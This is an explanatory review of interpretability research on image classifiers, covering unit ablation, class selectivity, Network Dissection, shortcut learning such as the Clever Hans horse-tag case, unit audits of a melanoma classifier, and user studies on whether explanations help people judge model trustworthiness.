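An average over many classes can hide a large effect on one of them. If a network's accuracy drops by 50 percentage points on one of 365 equally common classes, its overall accuracy drops by only 0.14 points.

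Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, therefore measured accuracy class by class. When they removed a unit that responds to beds from the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places, overall accuracy fell from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half the units in the layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

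With 365 classes, the worst-hit one will look bad partly by chance. But when Zhou and colleagues removed random directions instead of units, using the same kind of rotation as Bau and colleagues, the worst-hit class lost less accuracy. This extends the rotation experiment by suggesting that AlexNet's units are special in how they affect particular classes as well as in how they look to people.

Removing units with clearer concepts, as measured by IoU, did more damage to their worst-hit class, but class selectivity predicted this damage better. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to guess which class a unit's removal would hurt most, using only the unit's overlap with each of Network Dissection's concepts. It was right 38.7 per cent of the time on networks it had not seen. Guessing at random among the 365 classes would be right 0.27 per cent of the time, though always naming the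 most commonly damaged class would do better. A unit's concepts therefore give some information about what the network uses it for.

Zhou and colleagues also removed units in groups, each time adding the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a chosen class. On average, removing five units lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

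*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* reports a similar experiment on a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 scene types. For each type, the researchers ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one alone reduced accuracy. For ski resorts, the top four units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The middle column below gives accuracy at telling ski resorts from all other scenes, in a balanced test where guessing scores 50 per cent.

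| Units in the layer | Ski resort or not | All 365 classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| all 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| without the 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| without the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

For ski resorts, removing four units eliminates 55 per cent of the network's advantage over guessing, and removing 20 eliminates 89 per cent. The effect is similar on average across all 365 scene types, where removing each type's 20 most important units reduced mean accuracy to 53.0 per cent.

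This shows that each class depends on a small group of units, but the researchers chose the groups by how much removing them reduced accuracy, not by how clear they were. Units that rank among the four most important for many classes match their concepts better than units that matter to one class or none, but this is only a correlation. Zhou and colleagues had found that removing units with a higher IoU reduced overall accuracy less. Both results could hold if a clear unit helps many classes a little and slightly hinders others, but the two studies used different networks and measures of importance.

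### Removing trees and adding doors

A more direct test picks units by their labels, alters them, and checks whether the labelled thing changes. The same researchers did this in a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which turns random numbers into realistic images. Units in a GAN are active before the picture exists, so a "tree unit" can at most help to draw trees, not detect them.

In a GAN trained on photographs of churches, the researchers removed the 20 units with the highest IoU for trees. Across 10,000 generated images, the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3 per cent. Buildings stayed as they were, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. They also forced 20 door units to high values at chosen positions. Doors appeared on buildings, especially in place of a window, but almost never in the sky or on a tree.

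This is the best evidence here that labels can identify what units do, because the researchers chose the units by IoU alone. Still, nearly half the tree pixels remained. In *GAN Dissection* (2018), removing 20 units for tables or chairs from a GAN that draws conference rooms made the furniture smaller and sparser but rarely eliminated it. Other units must be able to draw these objects too, or the later layers can fill them in from the rest of the room.

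### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation tests what happens when a trained network loses a unit it learned to work with. It can't test whether the network needed to learn such units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, addressed this by adding average class selectivity, $\mu_{SI}$, to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

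A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. These are the results for a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet:

| $\alpha$ | Average selectivity | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | no significant difference from ordinary training |
| 5 | higher than in ordinary training | about 25% |

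Penalising selectivity moderately made the network more accurate, and rewarding it made the network less accurate even at the lowest setting. A smaller ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 didn't become more accurate, but the researchers could reduce its selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without lowering its accuracy. Reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by 2 points.

Leavitt and Morcos checked whether the penalty had only rotated selectivity from single units into combinations of units. They searched for the weighted sums of units with the highest selectivity, and those became less selective too. So the penalty did more than rotate the layers, unlike the change that Bau and colleagues made to AlexNet. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the most selective weighted sums stayed about as selective as before, so the network may still have represented classes there through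 combinations of units.

A later paper, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), complicates the conclusion that networks can do without selectivity. It reports that class-selective units are important for learning in the first epochs, a stage that Leavitt and Morcos hardly examined separately. It also describes a follow-up by Leavitt and Morcos in which more selective networks better withstood adversarial attacks (tiny changes to an image designed to cause a mistake), while less selective ones coped better with natural disturbances.

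### Why a class is not a concept

None of this shows that networks can do without clear concepts, because selectivity measures how strongly a unit prefers one class, not how clearly it represents one concept. In a network with ten classes, four of which have wheels, a wheel unit might have a mean value of 8 for each of those four and 0 for the other six. Then $\mu_{max}$ is 8 and $\mu_{-max}$ is 24/9, or 2.67, so the unit's selectivity is only 0.5, even though it responds only to wheels. A unit that responds to both snow and chairlifts would have a selectivity of 1 in a collection where only ski resorts contain either, even though it mixes two concepts.

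A penalty on class selectivity would therefore push the wheel unit towards responding to the other six classes, but it would also discourage the unit for snow and chairlifts. Leavitt and Morcos didn't measure how the penalty affected the match between units and concepts. The two measures may differ most for the units most relevant to Network Dissection, since a basic description such as "wheel" or "snow" is useful because many classes share it.

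### Clear units and correct answers

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, scored units directly against concepts and compared the scores with the network's accuracy. They extended Network Dissection by letting a label combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Their program starts with single concepts, adds one concept at a time and keeps the ten formulas with the highest IoU at each step. In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places, the average IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. One unit that Network Dissection labels "bullring" responds to most kinds of sports field.

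For each unit, they then calculated how often the network was right on the inputs that activated it. The network tended to be more accurate for units with a higher IoU, but the correlation was weak, at 0.31, and accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in accuracy between units.

The same analysis gave the opposite result for a language network that classifies whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The correlation was −0.60, so the network made more mistakes when its clearest units were active. Many of these units respond to a single word. One responds to "nobody" in the second sentence and raises the score for "contradiction", which is often right in the training data but ignores the rest of the sentence. Mu and Andreas explain the difference by the concepts tested, since objects and their parts are relevant to recognising a scene, while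 individual words are too simple to determine whether one sentence follows from another.

Neither correlation shows that clear units cause correct or incorrect answers. Clear units in the ResNet might be active on photographs that are easy to classify. Mu and Andreas warn against treating their labels as proof of causation.

Researchers also used the units' labels to choose changes to the inputs. A unit with a large weight for "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos, and when they pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the network's answer changed to "clean room". In the language network, they changed "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", and the answer became "contradiction". They correctly predicted how the networks would behave, but a pasted igloo changes many other units too, so these tests don't isolate the effect of one unit.

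### Information that a network holds but doesn't use

Newer studies have separated what a part of a network represents from what it contributes to the output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that counts black shapes on a grid. A vision transformer keeps one vector, called a token, for each patch of the image, and takes its answer from an extra token. For every layer, the researchers trained a simple classifier to read the total count from the token of a patch containing a shape. They also copied such tokens from the network's run on one image into its run on another and checked whether the answer changed.

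In the final layers, the classifier correctly predicted the count from an object's token more than 90 per cent of the time, but copying the token had no effect on the network's answer. In the middle layers, it predicted the count poorly, yet copying a token could change the answer. In one test, two images showed the same square, but only the first contained a rectangle. When the researchers copied the square's token from the first image's run into the second's, the network's answer changed from one to two.

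Part of the result for the final layers follows from the network's design. After the last exchange between tokens, a patch's token can no longer affect the answer, so its weight is effectively zero, like that of the lamp unit. The experiment also covers only one network and very simple images. But it is a clear case where choosing a layer by how well its tokens match the count leads to the wrong layer.

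Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, measured contributions throughout a ResNet-50. One simple measure multiplies a unit's value $h_j$ by the rate at which the output $y$ changes with it:

$$\text{contribution}_j = h_j \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}$$

For a layer directly before the output, this is the last column of the bedroom table. For most analyses, the researchers used a more stable method, which divides the top class's score among the units so that their shares add up to it. In every layer they examined, there were fewer units with large contributions than units with high activations. Some very active units lowered the score, which can't be seen in an activation map because its values are never negative.

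Melander and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder to find groups of units that tend to contribute together. To make the network fail on the spider class "black widow", they removed 2 per cent of a layer's units, chosen from the two groups most associated with that class. Accuracy on black widows fell sharply, while other classes were largely unaffected. Choosing units by their contributions required fewer removals than choosing them by their values. This supports the finding that a class depends on a few units, but it doesn't show that units with clear concepts matter more, because the groups were selected by class.

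The evidence from learned directions is also inconclusive. In an earlier comparison, Colin and colleagues found that removing a learned direction lowered the class score more than removing a unit. But *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that suppressing eight selected autoencoder variables one at a time in an aircraft classifier lowered the correct class's score by only 0.098 on average and changed no answers. Random suppression had almost no effect on the score, so the selected variables contributed to it, but none determined an answer alone.

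A label can also misidentify what activates a variable. In a transformer, information moves between patches, so a variable may be active at one place because of something elsewhere in the image. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) traced variables in CLIP to the patches that caused their values, and these were often not the patches where the variables were active. One variable appeared to respond to an open mouth, but its activation also depended on eyes and a nose. Overlap between active regions and labelled regions, the basis of Network Dissection, is therefore less reliable for transformers than for convolutional networks.

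### When units back each other up

If two units do the same job, removing either one may have no effect. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found image networks that represent some features in several units. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), another group confirmed Morcos and colleagues' single-unit results, but selectivity appeared mildly beneficial when the group removed many units together.

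A backup unit can be inactive until researchers remove the unit it replaces. For example, an image shows a bed on a carpet. Unit A responds to beds, and unit B, in a later layer, responds to beds only when A is inactive. The score for "bedroom" is A + B, so unit C, which responds clearly to carpets, has no weight in it.

| Removed | A | B | C | Score for "bedroom" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
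| nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Removing one unit at a time makes all three look useless, although the network needs at least one of A and B to recognise the bedroom. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that, in language models, testing single components in the intact network can fail to distinguish an inactive backup from an irrelevant part. It proposes removing one set of components first, then looking for others whose removal has become more damaging. In the table, the effect of removing B rises from 0 to 1 once A is gone, while the effect of removing C stays at 0.

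Image networks can compensate in a similar way. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) removed whole blocks of layers from a vision model, alone, in pairs and in groups, and compared this with changes of the same size that were unrelated to what the blocks computed. The compensation depended on what the blocks computed, not just on the size of the change.

A network may appear to have a backup for a removed unit when it has none. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), also about language models, describes later units that always oppose an earlier one. Suppose a unit adds 1 to a score and a later unit responds by subtracting 0.6. Removing the first unit also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.4, even though no other unit has taken over the job.

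The effect of removing a unit also depends on the value that replaces its output. Setting a unit to zero and setting it to its average remove different amounts of its signal, and Morcos and colleagues found that using the average lowered accuracy more on CIFAR-10. A large drop in accuracy therefore shows only that the trained network depends on the unit under that particular change, and a comparison with random changes of equal size helps to rule out the possibility that any such change would do as much damage. A small drop is weaker evidence that the network doesn't depend on the unit, because a clear unit with no effect of its own may still belong to a group the network depends on. Researchers can rarely rule this out, since a layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs and over 22 million groups of three.

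## What does disentanglement add to accuracy as a reason to trust a model?

Disentanglement can give people a reason to distrust an accurate model, because a clear unit may reveal that the model's answers depend on something irrelevant. It gives a much weaker reason for trust, because even if all the clear units look fine, there may be a fault in a part of the network that nobody can interpret.

### What a test score guarantees

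Suppose a network is right on 8,000 of 10,000 test images. If later images come from the same source, you can be 95 per cent confident that its accuracy on them will be between about 79.2 and 80.8 per cent. If it had instead made no mistakes on 3,000 test images, you could be equally confident that its error rate is below about 0.1 per cent. These figures hold even if nobody understands how the network works.

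A shortcut is a cue that accompanies the right answer in one collection of images but has no real connection with it, so it can stop working when the images come from somewhere else. Researchers call a model that relies on one a "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was reading the faces of the people who questioned him, and he couldn't answer when he couldn't see them. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that such models do well on their test sets and then fail in the real world. A test set usually comes from the same source as the training set, so it contains the same shortcuts.

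### Snow and source tags

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) deliberately trained a simple classifier to rely on a shortcut. They used 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, and the classifier's inputs were the values from one layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 new photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

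The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the two wrong ones were for a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students then saw the same photographs with explanations from LIME, which highlights the regions of an image that contribute most to the prediction. LIME finds these regions by approximating the classifier around that image with a simple linear model.

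| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted the classifier to work in the real world | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations helped the students notice the snow. But every student saw the same bad classifier, so the experiment can't show whether explanations help people tell bad classifiers from good ones or just make them more suspicious of both.

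In the other well-known case, nobody had planted the shortcut. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two models on Pascal VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarises small local patterns across an image. For horses, their scores were almost the same, at 81.60 for the network and 80.45 for the older model. (These are average precision scores, which measure how well a model ranks the photographs of a class above the rest.)

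The researchers explained both models with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the model's score $f(\mathbf{x})$ for an image among its pixels:

$$\sum_{p} R_p = f(\mathbf{x})$$

Here $R_p$ is the share of pixel $p$. The neural network's largest shares were on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's were often in the lower left corner, on a tag naming the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and the competition's organisers and entrants had overlooked it for years. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a horse photograph, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added one to a picture of a sports car, the classifier's answer changed to "horse".

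Most horse photographs have no tag, so the tag can't account for the whole score. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a program to group the explanations by similarity, and found that the classifier also used riders and the hurdles at horse shows. The same program exposed a shortcut in the neural network, which recognised some aeroplanes by the plain blue strips added to make their photographs square. The researchers had missed this when they looked through the explanations themselves.

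Both cases show that a model can score well for a bad reason, but neither is evidence for disentanglement, because the researchers found the shortcuts using heatmaps, without examining any individual units. A labelled unit could add a description of what the model responded to in the highlighted region.

### A garden classified as "cutting vegetables"

The argument for disentanglement as a second criterion is that it lets people see what a decision was based on and object to it. You can't tell from accuracy whether this is possible, because equally accurate networks can differ in disentanglement. Zhou and colleagues give an example in their longer paper, using the linear classifier for 40 human actions and a ResNet trained on Places.

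The researchers add up the values in each unit's activation map to get a single number, and the score for an action is a weighted sum of these numbers, as in the "bedroom" example. They rank the units by their contributions to the winning score and show each top unit's label with the region that activated it. For a photograph correctly classified as "fishing", the top units' labels were "person", "tree", "river" and "water".

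The classifier labeled one photograph of gardening "cutting vegetables". The second unit in the ranking was a table unit that had responded to the ground. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the classifier made its mistake because this unit detected the ground as a table. A heatmap would only have highlighted the ground, which is a relevant part of a gardening picture, so it would not have revealed the confusion with a table.

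However, ranking units by their contribution to the winning action doesn't show why that action beat the right one. Here are some invented numbers for the same photograph:

| Unit | Contribution to "cutting vegetables" | Contribution to "gardening" | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| person | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| table | 3.0 | −0.4 | 3.4 |
| plant | 0.4 | 2.4 | −2.0 |
| total | 7.4 | 6.0 | 1.4 |

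The person unit ranks first but doesn't affect the choice between the two actions. The table unit determines that choice, because without it "gardening" would score higher, 6.4 to 4.4. Zhou and colleagues report only the ranking, so their explanation is plausible but untested. Setting the table unit to zero and running the classifier again would test it.

It's also unclear whether the unit or its label was wrong. The unit may respond to any flat surface with things on it. If so, it worked as usual in the garden, and "table" is too narrow a name. Another photograph, which the classifier correctly called "gardening", makes this more likely. The labels for that photograph were "person", "arm", "plate" and "potted plant". A plate is as out of place in a garden as a table, but because the answer was right, nobody would have looked for a fault.

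### Auditing a whole network

An explanation of a model's output for one photograph is little help in understanding its output for the next. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to check all the units in a layer against a list of concepts that the model should or shouldn't use.

For each unit $k$, their program takes the images that activate it most, typically 30, and crops them to the relevant part. A network like CLIP, which represents images and text in the same space, turns each crop into a vector, and the average of these vectors, $\boldsymbol{\vartheta}_k$, stands for the unit. The researchers then write two lists of concepts, valid and spurious. For "ox", the valid list includes curved horns and a wide muzzle, and the spurious list includes palm trees. The unit's score for the valid list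 is

$$a_k^{\text{valid}} = \max_{v}\big[s(\boldsymbol{\vartheta}_v, \boldsymbol{\vartheta}_k) - s(\boldsymbol{\vartheta}_0, \boldsymbol{\vartheta}_k)\big]$$

where $s$ is cosine similarity, $v$ runs over the concepts in the list, and $\boldsymbol{\vartheta}_0$ is the vector for an empty description. The spurious list gives a second score in the same way. If neither score is above zero, a person should look at the unit's images. The program also estimates how much each unit contributes to each class, so that people can ignore units the model hardly uses.

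In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the units that contributed to "ox" included some for palm trees, carts and Indian people, probably because many of the training photographs show farmers at work. Dreyer and colleagues audited 26 more classes and found that none relied on valid concepts alone. The network used snow to recognise shovels, children to recognise screwdrivers, and Black people to recognise steel drums.

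That result doesn't measure how many mistakes these units cause. To test this for "ox", the researchers generated pictures that contained the spurious features but no ox. Each feature alone did little harm, because the network's score for "ox" still separated these pictures almost perfectly from real photographs of oxen (AUC above 0.98). When a palm tree, a cart and an Indian person appeared together, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half the pictures. The standard is also strict, since a single spurious unit is enough for a class to fail, and a cart can be a reasonable clue that an ox may be nearby.

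An audit of this kind also needs clear units, because a unit that mixes several concepts tends to score low on both lists. Dreyer and colleagues found several such units in VGG-16. In their experiments, wider and more accurate networks matched the valid concepts better, and they conclude that interpretability and trustworthiness are closely tied. That conclusion doesn't follow for the networks that scored low, because an unclear unit may respond to something sensible that can't be identified with this audit.

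### From clear units to a trustworthy model

For clear units to justify trust in a model, five things have to be true:

1. The clear units cover most of what the network computes.
2. They drive its decisions.
3. Their labels are right.
4. They keep their meaning on new images.
5. The people who read them act well on what they see.

Distrusting a model takes much less evidence than trusting it. If one correctly labelled unit responds to something irrelevant and has a large effect on the model's answers, that is a good reason to distrust the model, even if you know little about the rest of the network. So disentanglement is more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out.

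The question of coverage came up when Dreyer and colleagues tried to repair a VGG-16 that distinguishes melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from other skin lesions. Their audit found that some units matched signs that dermatologists use, such as irregular streaks, but others responded to reddened skin, blue plasters or the rulers in clinical photographs. The network treated red skin and plasters as strong evidence against melanoma, and rulers as slight evidence for it. These shortcuts could be dangerous, because the network might miss a melanoma photographed on reddened skin.

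The researchers removed the 40 of the layer's 512 units that they had linked to these shortcuts. Accuracy on ordinary images improved slightly, but the network remained highly sensitive to the shortcuts. Adding a red tint to images of other lesions still reduced its accuracy on them by over 20 per cent. Only retraining on images with artificial plasters, rulers and tints greatly reduced the problem. Much of the network's response to redness must therefore have come from units that the audit hadn't linked to it.

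The direction of the error is also unexpected, because a red tint should have made the network more likely to classify these lesions correctly if redness counted only as evidence against melanoma. The audit seems to have found a real problem but described it incompletely. Removing the 40 units would not have been enough to make the model safe.

Clear units do not necessarily drive a network's decisions. Ablation studies show that a unit can match its concept well and have almost no effect on the answer. The labels can also be wrong, and the more labels an explanation uses, the more likely it is to include a wrong one. In Zhou and colleagues' check of AlexNet's fifth layer, raters accepted 75 per cent of the program's labels for object units. If errors were independent, an explanation with four such labels would have all four right only 32 per cent of the time. This figure is rough, because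 the ResNet's labels may be better than AlexNet's, but even one wrong label can lead a reader to look for the wrong fault.

A unit's label can also become wrong when the images change, even if the network doesn't. Network Dissection chooses the label using one collection of photographs, so the label, like test accuracy, describes behavior on similar images. The garden may be an example, since a unit that mostly detects tables in one collection could detect bare ground in another.

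Zhou and colleagues' retraining experiment suggests how this happens. When an ImageNet network was retrained on Places, 117 units changed concepts. Of these, 47 moved to a concept with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture, 18 to one with similar colours and 13 to a similar type of object, while eight showed no clear resemblance. Retraining changes the network's weights, so this isn't quite the same as showing new images to a fixed network. Still, many of these units probably detected a simple visual pattern that fits more than one concept, and such a unit could easily respond to something unexpected in new surroundings.

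### What people do with explanations

Even if all the other conditions were met, people would still have to use the explanations well. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 950 participants and four methods. GradCAM draws a heatmap for an ordinary network. BagNet is a network that adds up evidence from small regions of the image. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the image with prototypes, which are small patches from the training photographs.

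In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible answers and chose the answer they thought was correct, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The photographs showed birds, and the researchers hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

| Method | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct answer chosen when the model was right | Correct answer chosen when the model was wrong |
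| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | – |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | – |

Participants believed most of the model's wrong predictions with every explanation method. With GradCAM, they were only about five percentage points more likely to believe a correct prediction than a wrong one. Explanations would be most useful when the model is wrong, but in those cases GradCAM's heatmaps left participants close to guessing.

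Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations create trust even in wrong predictions. But they had no comparison group without explanations, because those participants would have had no basis for their judgments. The trust may therefore come from a tendency to believe a computer's answer. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also objects that the study hid the prototypes' activation values and sorted the prototypes by class, which isn't how many of these models work. It further objects that the study relied on fine-grained ratings of vague concepts.

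None of the four methods names units, so the results apply to disentanglement only by analogy. People may find it easier to object to the label "table" on a patch of bare soil than to an unlabelled red blur. The prototype models are the closest comparison, because their designers meant people to recognise the parts they use. But participants' ratings of how similar two parts looked barely correlated with ProtoTree's similarity scores (0.06). Building a model out of visible parts doesn't guarantee that people will find two parts similar when the model does.

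Finding a shortcut that nobody has mentioned is harder still. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models on images in which one class had an added text tag, striped pattern or blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to other images changed its answer to that class more than 85 per cent of the time. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Only some participants knew that there might be a shortcut.

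Participants saw heatmaps, a ranking of the most influential training images, TCAV scores, or only the model's predictions. TCAV measures how much a class score depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. None of the explanations helped participants who hadn't been warned. Only TCAV helped those who had been warned, and only for visible cues. The study also found that heatmaps can highlight cues the model doesn't rely on.

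One reason for this failure is that a shortcut may be absent from the images people check. If none of them has a tag, a faulty model's explanations can look just like a sound model's. TCAV avoids this problem only if the user thinks to test for tags. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may be effective against unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score for comparing how effective different kinds are.

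A survey of units has an advantage in finding unknown shortcuts, because it starts from whatever activates each unit most. Dreyer and colleagues looked at the images that most activated the units matching none of their prepared labels, and found units for watermarks, palm trees and Indian people. This is promising, but they had built the tool and knew what kind of thing they were looking for. A fair test would give the same survey to people who don't know whether the model has a fault, as Adebayo and colleagues did with the other methods.

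### Trust without reading units

The opposing view is that better tests can justify trust without any explanation. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues' own work, a classifier trained to tell online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity was right on 94.0 per cent of its test set. It relied partly on the word "Posting" in message headers, which appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, nearly all of them about atheism. A second version, trained without many such cues, scored 88.6 per cent, so the worse classifier did better on the usual test.

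The researchers then collected web pages on the two religious positions from a different source. The original classifier scored 57.3 per cent on these pages, and the cleaned one scored 69.0 per cent. Crowd workers who saw explanations were also good at choosing the better classifier, but testing on the new pages identified it without anyone having to read an explanation or suspect the headers.

A new source is a good test only if it doesn't share the shortcut. More horse photographs from the same website would probably have had the same tags. It's also hard to tell what to fix from a drop in accuracy alone. Reading a model can help people decide what to test. Lapuschkin and colleagues saw the tag in a heatmap and then confirmed its effect by moving it between pictures. Dreyer and colleagues read "palm tree" from a unit and then generated pictures of palm trees. Both groups found a possible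 fault by reading the model, then used altered or generated pictures to see how much it mattered.

Monitoring a model in use, by checking a sample of its answers, can catch problems that earlier tests missed, and it doesn't depend on clear units either. But it works only when someone can find out the right answer, and when a model misses a melanoma, the right answer may come too late to help the patient.

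Clear units may even do harm if they make people overconfident. Colin and colleagues found that people were most confident about a network whose directions they often misunderstood. In Kim and colleagues' study, participants rated their understanding at 3.8 out of 5 after the task, then at 3.5 after seeing their results.

On average, the same participants would give up explanations only for a model that was at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate in a low-risk setting, such as identifying birds for education, or 10.9 points more accurate for self-driving cars, where mistakes can kill. A difference of 10.9 points means 1,090 more errors in every 10,000 decisions. Some may have hoped that explanations would let them catch errors, which would be a sensible reason to accept a less accurate model, but the participants had just believed most of the wrong predictions they were shown.
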